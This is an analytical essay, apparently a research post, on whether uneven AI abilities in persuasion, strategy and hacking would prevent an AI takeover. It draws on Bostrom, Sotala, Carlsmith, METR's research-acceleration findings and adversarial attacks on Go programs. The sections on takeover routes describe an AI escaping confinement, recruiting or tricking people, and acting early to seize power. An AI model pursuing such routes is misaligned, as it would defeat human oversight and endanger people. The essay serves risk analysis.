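| Earning the trust of a group | Months to years | High | Few records, mostly private |
| Long-range strategy | Years | Very high, since luck affects the result | Games, histories, business cases |
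| Coordination among AI agents | Minutes to days | As low as for the joint task | Unlimited joint projects |

Persuasion in conversation can be checked, though not in the way a proof can. A researcher can ask people their opinion before and after a conversation, and a seller can count purchases. A company whose model talks to real customers can collect such feedback without simulating customers. It is harder to check whether the new opinion lasts, or whether the customer will trust the same adviser next year.

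Strategy is hard for AI to learn, partly because a good plan can fail through bad luck and a poor one can succeed. Historical records also don't show what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Opponents adapt, so a plan that worked once may not work again. Games offer quick feedback, and DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing millions of games against itself. Politics has no complete set of rules, so an AI can't practice it in the same way.

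Of the three abilities, coordination among AI agents has the best prospects. Developers can have copies of a model build software together as often as they like and score the results with tests. The practice is nearly the same as the real work because it uses the same computers and the same kind of partners. This advantage disappears when the joint goal is vague, as it was when Mollick asked for "polish" and got 204 sections of rules.

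If the causes above are the main ones, AI agents should become good first at coordinating on projects whose results can be checked, then at persuading individuals, and last at long-range strategy. This order is an inference from training conditions, and nobody has yet confirmed it by measurement.

### The case that unevenness will last

Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, argues that AI may keep improving and still be bad at important things. Helen Toner works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The case rests on five premises about how tasks differ:

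1. Some tasks are much easier to verify than others. Reinforcement learning has done a lot for mathematics and code, but it is hard to define a score for business strategy, or even for arranging several children's summer camps.
2. Some work comes with its context in writing. A programmer can paste a codebase into a model's input. One of Toner's colleagues manages research finances partly by knowing which official documents are out of date and whom to ask for an exception.
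3. Some settings contain adversaries. Nobody tries to trick a scientist's AI assistant, but hackers attack systems on the open web and enemies attack military ones.
4. Some apparently mental work depends on physical experience. A chemist can ask a senior colleague for advice by video, but the advice draws on decades of tinkering in the laboratory.
5. Relationships involve more than one-to-one messages. Managing a video call full of people with conflicting interests is a different skill from chatting, and so is earning a supplier's trust over several years.

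The premise about verification has the most evidence, including METR's later results. The premise about context seems the least likely to last. An organisation that wants AI to do its paperwork can write down what its staff know, and an agent with a lasting memory could learn the rest by working there for months. Adversaries matter a great deal for takeover, because an AI system that tried to seize control would face people trying to deceive and stop it. The premise about relationships matters mainly for institutions, where decisions often need several people's support.

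Even though tasks differ, the gaps in AI abilities will last only if developers find no good substitute for the feedback that some tasks lack. Toner's examples of failure cannot settle whether they will find one, because the examples come from models that are now old. In one, a version of Claude running a small shop passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15.

Toner allows that AI could eventually surpass humans at most or all things, but focuses on the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. Toner compares this process to hot and cold fluid mixing, where the temperature evens out in the end but the turbulence along the way affects everything in the fluid.

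### Gaps that have closed

Several earlier gaps closed within a few years. Lee notes that language models struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago and have since solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, also reports METR's estimates of the length of programming tasks that successive models could complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. That length grew roughly 1,440-fold, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

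Gains in domains with excellent feedback are weak evidence of gains in strategy. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Other gaps closed even though there was no easy way to check the models' work. No test can prove that an essay is well written, yet GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Models learned to write mainly by imitating a huge number of examples. The lack of an easy check therefore slows progress more than it prevents it, at least when people have left plenty of examples to learn from. People have left fewer examples of long-range strategy.

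### AI research as a way to close the rest

Conversion, the use of one ability to gain another, could close the remaining gaps if AI systems become good enough at AI research to find better ways of training persuasion or strategy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index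 that combines many benchmarks, growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to more complex work.

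Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more research labour a doubling of the pace of AI progress implies. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If training compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Developing new methods requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, methods improve at a pace proportional to √(labour × compute), so with compute unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find, and warns that such a speed-up could compound very quickly.

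Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent.

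Controlled tests suggest that newer AI models speed up work on narrow tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR fixed the task in advance, so the pilot did not test whether AI can choose a worthwhile problem.

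OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Humans still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. AI abilities are uneven even within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from Epoch AI's early tests that it cannot.

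Conversion can work without full automation, because human researchers can supply the judgement that AI lacks. Conversion could also work for strategy in principle. People learn to plan from one lifetime of experience and some reading, so the skill does not require millions of scored attempts. A better learning method might let a machine do the same.

How quickly faster research can improve a weak ability depends on why the ability is weak. If AI is weak at strategy because nobody has found a method for improving it, faster research should help directly. If it is weak because nobody knows which plans succeed until years later, researchers who work ten times faster still have to wait for the results. They can build better simulations, but they need real-world evidence to check them. METR's assessment shows faster progress on well-specified tasks but gives no direct evidence that this progress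 leads to better persuasion or strategy.

### Relative and absolute gaps

Much of the debate about whether unevenness will last conflates relative gaps, between a system's stronger and weaker abilities, with absolute gaps, between an ability and the level a task requires. A system's abilities can stay uneven, or become more uneven, even as each one rises past the level its task requires.

Suppose a system's mathematical ability is 5 standard deviations above the human average and rises by 2 a year, while its strategic ability is 1 below the average and rises by 0.5 a year. Suppose also that a certain plan requires strategic ability 2 above the average. The system reaches that level after six years, when its mathematical ability is 17 above the average. The relative gap between the two abilities has grown from 6 to 15, so the system is more uneven than before, but it no longer has an absolute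 gap for this plan.

Mineault and colleagues describe something similar in real models. They divided the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time by the length it completes 50 percent of the time. This ratio is about 0.04 for people and has stayed near 0.2 for models since GPT-4, so models' success rate falls more steeply than people's as tasks get longer. Compared with people, models are still weak on tasks well beyond their 50 percent length, even though that length rose 240-fold for the leading model over the same period, from 4 minutes to 16 hours.

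Toner's argument therefore supports the claim that AI's weak abilities will keep trailing its strong ones much better than the claim that they will stay weak in absolute terms. The gap gives people some protection while an ability needed for a takeover remains below the required level. How long this lasts depends on how fast the weak ability improves, and exceptional strength in mathematics shortens the period only if it can be converted into progress on that ability.

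## Which abilities are needed to take power

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) contains the best-known list of abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. The list has six strategically important tasks, and a system that excels sufficiently at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

| Superpower | Main skills | What an AI could do with it | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
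| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Raise its own intelligence | The rest of civilisation combined |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals, overcome intelligent opposition | Strategic rivals |
| Social manipulation | Understanding people, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruit helpers, talk its way out of confinement, sway states and organisations | The people it tries to influence |
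| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Escape, steal money and computing power, hijack infrastructure | Computer security experts |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies, such as biotechnology | Create weapons and surveillance systems, settle space | The rest of civilisation combined |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people pay for | Buy influence, services and hardware | The rest of civilisation combined |

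The last column comes from near the end of Bostrom's chapter. For three of the superpowers, a system's ability must substantially exceed the combined ability of everyone else in the world. For the other three, strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, it only has to be high compared with that of its human opponents. *Superintelligence 8* applies the stricter test to all six, which makes some of them look harder to acquire than they are in the book.

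The two standards can differ greatly. An AI that did more AI research than any single company would fall well short of outdoing all other researchers and machines combined. An AI trying to get a technician's password would only have to outwit the technician.

Bostrom concludes that only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. This must be true of economic productivity, for example, because if one system outproduces everyone else combined, nobody else can do the same. It need not be true of hacking, since two systems could both be far better than the security experts they face.

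Mathematics is not on the list, and it matters for power mainly through the skills it supports, such as AI research, hacking and engineering. Bostrom thought that an early AI able to improve its own intelligence might well resemble a clever but socially inept programmer, because improving intelligence is similar to mathematics and programming. AI in late 2026 looks somewhat like this. Bostrom's point that an AI could eventually overcome its early weaknesses applies to social skills too.

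### Systems with only some of the superpowers

Bostrom is unsure whether a system with some of the superpowers could remain unable to acquire the rest for long. Building a machine with even one of them appears to be "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general intelligence. He describes two possible exceptions: a very large group of humanlike minds that has the economic productivity superpower but lacks the strategizing one, and a specialised engineering AI that is brilliant at designing molecular machines but has no other skills.

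Bostrom then points out that to turn designs into working products, the engineering AI might have to interpret what its users want, predict how a design will behave in the real world, cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials. An AI that could do all this would have a much wider range of abilities than the example suggests.

A system with one superpower might also use it to gain others. Intelligence amplification is the most direct and powerful way to do this. A system that excelled at strategizing might instead arrange for people to improve it, for instance by getting AI researchers to concentrate their work on it.

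Bostrom claims that a system can start with a few abilities and develop the rest. This applies when no other agent is competing with the system. It then has time to develop them, so its starting level hardly matters above a certain minimum. According to Bostrom, present-day humanity already exceeds that minimum. If humanity were united, patient and careful about risks to its survival, it could eventually settle much of the universe without becoming more intelligent. When opponents can interfere, however, a system's abilities have to be high enough compared with theirs while it is still developing the rest.

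One of the book's scenarios, which Bostrom takes from Yudkowsky, shows how much an AI might achieve with a single superpower. The AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into a primitive molecular machine, orders the materials from commercial laboratories, and gets someone to mix them through payment or trickery. It then uses that machine to build better ones. Bostrom points out that only the design work requires more than human ability. A human thought of the plan, and strangers trick people into following instructions every day.

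An uneven system could in theory carry out the plan in Bostrom's scenario if it were exceptionally good at molecular engineering. But the scenario assumes that the machine it describes is possible and works without years of trial and error in a laboratory, and that nobody intervenes. Bostrom presents the scenario as an illustration and warns against fixating on its details.

### Whether intelligence brings power

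In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans their great power over nature. Davis replies that the much larger improvement in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead resemble the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far larger brain but does not control what happens to mice.

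*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that the risk is serious, but it makes a similar point. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* argues that changes in human intelligence cannot explain the enormous growth in human power over the past 20,000 years, and credits accumulated knowledge and skills instead.

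This supports Davis's view that intelligence alone brings little power. It is less reassuring about AI, because models learn from human writing and so start with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to accumulate, though not the factories, armies and governments that people built using it.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a 2015 reply to Davis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that differences between animals are a poor guide to what machines could do. Davis had written that running a machine faster only saves time, but MIRI answers that time is a huge advantage. If AI scientists differed from human ones only in thinking a million times faster, they could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

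These figures apply only to thinking. If people spend five years of a project thinking and another five building equipment and waiting for results, thinking a million times faster would shorten the project from ten years to about five. MIRI acknowledges in a footnote that if a breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build one may matter more than speed of thought.

Davis also argues that some abilities depend on others. The social manipulation superpower requires moral understanding, because an AI that did not understand what people consider moral would be at a great disadvantage in manipulating them. Davis doubts that it would be technically hard to make an AI with this understanding follow human morality. MIRI disagrees, since someone can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them.

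The objection shows that intelligence does not always lead to power, but some particular set of abilities might still be enough to take it. MIRI accepts that intelligence has many dimensions, and asks whether a self-improving AI's other abilities would improve along with its programming ability or "lag far behind".

### Crucial capabilities and two levels of advantage

A superintelligence is dangerous because it would have the abilities needed to take power, so a system with only those abilities would be dangerous too. Kaj Sotala calls them crucial capabilities in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). Sotala concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects that there are others. On this view, the fact that intelligence has many dimensions is not reassuring, since an AI only has to excel in the ones needed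 for a takeover.

How capable an AI must be to take power depends on its surroundings and its position. Better defences against biological weapons, for example, raise the skill an attacker needs. Sotala notes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only human-level intelligence.

Sotala distinguishes two levels of advantage:

- A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom, is large enough to achieve complete world domination.
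- A major strategic advantage is large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious damage to human well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths.

The lower level matters because an AI might cause a catastrophe without controlling the world. It might act even when it expects to fail. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of seizing power now. Waiting would give it time to prepare, but a rival AI would probably act first, so its overall chance would fall to 5 percent. If the AI cares only about seizing power, it does better to act now, and a failed attempt could still kill millions of people. Sotala adds that the resulting turmoil could weaken institutions and make the next AI that gets out of control more dangerous.

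Causing a catastrophe and taking over probably require different capability profiles. An AI that excels only at cyberwarfare might do enormous damage, but lasting control would also require holding off opponents and keeping power stations, factories and data centres running. Sotala's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about catastrophe than about takeover.

Carlsmith's definition of "advanced capability" also requires a system to outperform the best humans only at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller systems, but it should come close to automating the tasks completely.

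Carlsmith's capability requirement is lower than Bostrom's, because outperforming the best humans at research takes much less than outperforming the rest of civilisation combined. Carlsmith adds two conditions. The system must make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and it must understand the consequences of gaining power about as well as people do. Neither condition requires superhuman ability. The uneven system could therefore meet Carlsmith's definition through its skill at hacking, even if its planning were only competent. The gapped system would not meet it if one of its gaps were in planning.

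Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold, so some systems that meet it may not be very threatening, and doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. Sotala's crucial capabilities are sufficient by definition, but the definition does not specify how good an AI has to be at hacking or persuasion. Neither Carlsmith nor Sotala gives a test for whether a particular model could take over.

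### Several abilities per route, several routes

Sotala's and Carlsmith's approaches are compatible, because each route to power requires several abilities together, but any one route is enough. Sotala stresses that any one of many developments could lead to disaster. Carlsmith sets out six premises that must all be true for AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and multiplies their probabilities to reach about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised this estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022.

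Let *a*ᵢ be a system's level of ability *i*, and let *t*ᵢₖ be the level that route *k* to power requires. Route *k* is open if *a*ᵢ ≥ *t*ᵢₖ for every ability *i* that the route requires. The system has the abilities to take power if at least one route is open.

Two common arguments about AI takeover leave out a premise. One is that AI cannot take over because it is bad at persuasion, which follows only if every route to power requires persuasion. The other is that AI can take over because it is superhuman at hacking, which follows only if some route requires no other ability that the AI lacks.

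In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI becomes superintelligent, prepares in secret and then acts openly. To escape from an isolated computer, it can persuade the people guarding it or exploit a security flaw. To act in the physical world, it can take over robots, recruit human helpers or buy services. In the open phase, it can use a new weapon, hack into existing ones, manipulate financial markets or hijack political processes. An AI that was weak at persuasion would lose some of these options but keep others. But every version follows a long-term plan, so a serious weakness in strategy might block them all.

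A shared requirement like this limits how much danger extra routes can add. Suppose that each route requires three abilities and that a future system has a 50 percent chance of having each one, independently of the others. A single route then has a 12.5 percent chance of being open. If there are ten routes with no requirements in common, the chance that at least one is open is 74 percent. If all ten require strategy but share no other requirement, the chance is 47 percent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 50 percent.

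In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) lists four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage and notes that an AI could use more than one. For instance, an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power might later find a way to become far more powerful.

Some routes to power appear to require only one superpower. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The post is described as speculative by its own text, and it does not address whether other countries would respond with military force. If they did, the leading country would also have to deter or defeat them, which would require more than economic productivity.

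### How far a peak can make up for a gap

So far, each ability has been either good enough or not. In practice, more of one ability can sometimes make up for less of another. As an illustration, take two systems with two abilities each. The uneven one scores 16 and 1, and the even one scores 4 and 4. Which is better depends on how the abilities combine:

| How the abilities combine | (16, 1) | (4, 4) | When it applies |
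|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 16 | 4 | Either ability is enough by itself |
| Arithmetic mean | 8.5 | 4 | The results of the two abilities add up |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 4 | The results multiply |
| Harmonic mean | about 1.9 | 4 | Two equal stages of work follow each other |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | The weaker ability sets the limit |

Suppose an uneven AI system scores 16 on one ability and 1 on another, while an even system scores 4 on both. The systems tie when the result depends on the product of the two scores. For example, a campaign that reaches 16 million people and persuades 1 percent of them wins 160,000 supporters, and so does one that reaches 4 million and persuades 4 percent. The even system is faster on a project with two consecutive stages, each needing a different ability and 16 units of work, if the scores are units completed per day. It takes 4 days for each stage and finishes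 in 8, while the uneven system takes 1 day for one stage and 16 for the other and finishes in 17.

Improving the uneven system's stronger ability does little when the weaker ability matters most. Raising the stronger ability's score from 16 to 32 increases the harmonic mean of the two scores only from 1.88 to 1.94 and leaves the minimum at 1. Raising the weaker ability's score from 1 to 2 increases the harmonic mean to 3.56 and doubles the minimum.

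An AI's chance of success on any single route to power is probably limited mostly by the weakest of the abilities that route requires. Brilliant hacking does not help much if the plan it serves is bad. But an AI can choose the route that suits it best, so its overall chance of taking power depends on its best route. An AI with uneven abilities is therefore most dangerous when some route depends almost entirely on the abilities it is strongest in.

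A system can also change its method so that the weak ability matters less. An AI that negotiated poorly but earned a lot of money could hire skilled negotiators. MIRI makes a similar point about research, suggesting that developers might leave computer vision unsolved and have a blind but otherwise capable AI work on it. Such substitutes carry risks. The negotiators, for example, might work out what they were helping with and report it.

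### Chess, Go and opponents who look for gaps

Chess programs overtook people mainly by calculation. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second. Leading grandmasters were still better at judging which positions were promising in the long run. Some tried to exploit this, sometimes successfully, by steering games into blocked positions where calculation helped less. But as programs improved, they found strong moves in almost any position a human could bring about, so their lack of a grandmaster's judgement stopped mattering.

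In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays so badly in general that amateurs beat it.

The attacking program lets KataGo, a superhuman Go program, build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. The same trick worked on other superhuman programs. People did not find the flaw unaided, but human experts learned the trick by studying the attacking program's games and could then beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur can copy it too.

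Repairing the flaw has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three approaches:

- **Practice on known traps.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker. But a new one beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games with an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away stones. Another used a larger ring to win 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, the newest tested. KataGo was then using 65,536 search steps per move, about a thousand times as many as it needs for superhuman play.
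- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the earlier attackers, but the final attacker won 42 percent of games against it at 65,536 search steps.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers trained a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network design that differs from KataGo's. A ring attack beat it in 78 percent of games.

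The repairs made attacks harder. One attacker trained from an early starting point won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender when the defender used 512 search steps per move, but only 4 percent when the defender used 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' account of the work, compares the contest to the arms race in cybersecurity.

The flaw appeared in both kinds of network, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program practises only against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, so the rings were rare in training, like the nearly solved boards in Bhatia's sliding-tile puzzle.

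A gap in a system's abilities matters much more when an opponent can steer the contest towards it. People resisting a takeover would look for such gaps, and they have one of the advantages that attackers of the Go program KataGo had. Those attackers could query its network as often as they liked and practise against a frozen copy that never learned from its losses. An AI company can likewise test copies of its own model in any number of simulated situations.

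A known gap in an AI's abilities may not last. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, so a developer could close a gap during ordinary training once someone had pointed it out. In a real conflict, people might also get only a few attempts to exploit a gap, and the AI might change its behaviour after the first.

Software and human organisations have weaknesses that their everyday performance does not reveal, and an AI could look for them too. The Go results suggest that the advantage goes to whichever side can practise against the other. An AI can practise breaking into a copy of an operating system millions of times, but it can't practise on a copy of a parliament or a company's board.

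## Long-range strategy as the possible missing ability

In every version of Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI follows a plan that runs for years. An AI that planned no better than its human opponents would lose much of its advantage. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue that AI may never be much better than people at strategy, however intelligent it becomes, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans. They do expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific discovery.

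If they are right, a shortage of training data is not the main obstacle. Strategy may instead have a ceiling, as tic-tac-toe does. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly because it is so easy, whereas the distant future may be too uncertain for anyone to plan for well. Even a system far above human level at everything else would then be only slightly better than people at strategy.

### The argument step by step

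Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it requires planning across long periods, many people and great complexity. Choosing stocks to hold for a week is short-term, while raising a company's value over a decade is long-term. The most important factor is whether someone can judge the work before seeing its results. A bridge has to stand for many years, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. By contrast, nobody can assess a company's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

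The argument has five steps:

1. People will use AI too. An AI with long-term goals therefore has to compete with people who have the help of AI systems with short-term goals, such as programming tools and AI engineers.
2. For humans to lose control, AI systems with long-term goals must be much more useful than other AI in several key fields. Otherwise people could match them using short-term systems.
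3. Large social systems contain many agents who are hard to predict. Uncertainty grows with time until even the best forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb.
4. Beyond that horizon, extra intelligence adds little.
5. AI therefore gains most in work that people can judge on its own terms, and the condition in step 2 probably fails.

The first step of the argument, that the contest would not be between AI and unaided humans, is correct. But a team of people and AI does not always keep its advantage over AI alone. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer contributed anything. People defending themselves with AI would also need those systems to be reliable and on their side.

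The second step may overstate how much long-term planning an AI would need. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* argues that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would make simple, short-term plans that use its strengths, such as breaking into as many computers as possible, instead of complex long-term ones. Such an AI would still need to keep what it had gained, but it might not need to plan better than anyone else over a decade.

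### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman illustrate the argument with two hypothetical competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI.

In the first company, the AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and may suggest some of its own. It has to explain how each decision would improve something people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive makes the decision and can later check whether market share rose.

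In the second company, the AI chief executive chooses a whole strategy. The individual steps may not bring visible progress, there is no short explanation of why the strategy works, and it succeeds only if the company follows it to the end. Chess programs make moves like this. A program may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves.

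Barak and Edelman see strong evidence that AI can make good low-level decisions once someone has set the strategy, and they think it could plausibly be a useful adviser. They see little or no evidence for the kind of long-range strategy an AI chief executive would need, since a plan with many branches is worth much less when nobody can list the possible responses. They also doubt that a company's board would follow such a plan blindly, because people disagree even about how good human chief executives are. Steve Jobs, for instance, succeeded at Apple but failed at NeXT.

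An AI chief executive might instead have superhuman intuition and make excellent decisions it could not explain. Barak and Edelman cannot rule this out, but they see no evidence for it in the successes of deep learning.

The thought experiment leaves out the possibility that an AI chief executive could follow ordinary strategies that any board would understand, and carry them out faster and more cheaply than a person. The all-AI company could then win without planning any further ahead than its rival.

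It may also be hard to keep an AI adviser from becoming the chief executive in practice. Another LessWrong commenter asks how easily a human with an AI adviser turns into an AI with a human attached. If the adviser's suggestions usually beat the human's own ideas, overruling them costs money, and competition pushes companies to approve whatever the AI recommends. A third commenter on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* suggests that the human might remain useful where power depends on winning other people's trust. A team led by a human may do better there than an AI of equal ability because it seems less dangerous.

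### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman support the fourth step with data on the cognitive ability of Swedish men, who took tests when they enlisted in the army:

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
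| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Chief executives of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. They add that companies paying such high salaries would presumably hire cleverer people if doing so helped.

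But leaders can have moderate scores even if intelligence matters a great deal. Suppose that nine independent traits, including intelligence, count equally towards success, and that companies hire people whose combined score is three standard deviations above average. Their expected score on each trait is then only 3/√9 = 1 standard deviation above average. Each of these leaders would still benefit as much from more intelligence as from an equal increase in any other trait.

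A larger study using the same army tests supports this reading. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) covers 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom had run companies. The median chief executive of a large company ranked above 83 percent of men in cognitive ability, 92 percent in traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, and 74 percent in height. He ranked above 95 percent on all three combined.

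Adams and colleagues also found that pay and company size rose almost in a straight line with these traits. If extra ability stopped helping at some level within the human range, the line should flatten there. However, the traits explained little of the differences between chief executives, and only about a tenth of the extra pay that leaders of large companies received. More than 100 times as many men had a better combination of traits but worked in lower management, so being clever is clearly not enough to make someone a successful leader.

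Neither set of data can show what superhuman ability would add. The people with the highest scores think at roughly the same speed as everyone else and can attend only one meeting at a time. An AI might run thousands of copies of itself or read every document in a company, and no test of 18-year-olds measures those abilities. They could give an AI a large advantage even if higher scores give people only a small one.

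Edelman later agreed with a critic that this might be the weakest part of the essay, but added that even if more intelligence helped chief executives, they might be able to get the same benefit from short-term AI. The essay is closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Weather is the standard example of a limit on prediction. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow rapidly, and after about ten days a detailed simulation predicts worse than the historical average for that place and time of year. Better measurement extends such forecasts surprisingly little. If errors double every day and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about ten days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more days.

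Barak and Edelman expect politics and business to behave similarly. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions of moderate difficulty, because a rule of thumb is enough for easy questions and even sophisticated statistics do no better than chance on impenetrable ones.

The argument requires the limit to lie close to what people can already do. Barak and Edelman illustrate this with a sketch rather than a measured curve. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which describes training language models to forecast, accepts that social systems are predictable only up to a limit but says that nobody yet knows where it is. One LessWrong commenter takes the claim to mean that even a computer the size of Jupiter could not run a company much better than a person does. A claim that strong needs much more evidence than the weather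 example provides.

Another objection is that some things remain predictable over long periods. Economic growth and technological progress have followed trends for many decades, so a planner might exploit them. Barak answered, in the comments on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, that simple rules capture such trends well enough, and that everything else is noise in the long run. Complicated rules are also more sensitive to noise. This is a good answer for forecasting whether the economy will grow, but it is less convincing for deciding which technology to develop first, where a planner might need to understand many details.

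### Advantages that do not depend on foresight

Even if nobody can see far ahead, one side may still be much better at getting what it wants, because a small edge can add up over many decisions. Suppose an AI and a rival compete over a series of independent decisions, and the AI has a 52 percent chance of winning each one. The AI has about a 66 percent chance of winning most of 101 decisions, 90 percent for 1,001 and more than 99.99 percent for 10,001.

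How much compounding helps depends on the number of separate decisions. A trading firm makes thousands a day, and its errors largely cancel out. A government may decide whether to go to war only a few times in a decade, and one mistake can outweigh all its other decisions. The argument from compounding is therefore stronger for business and finance than for the most dramatic contests over power.

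Speed can also replace foresight. If forecasts in some market are reliable for only a month, a company that needs three months to approve a plan always acts on outdated information. An AI that decides within a day can act while its forecast is still good, observe the result and correct its mistakes. People with AI advisers would gain some of this speed, but they would lose it wherever a human had to approve each step.

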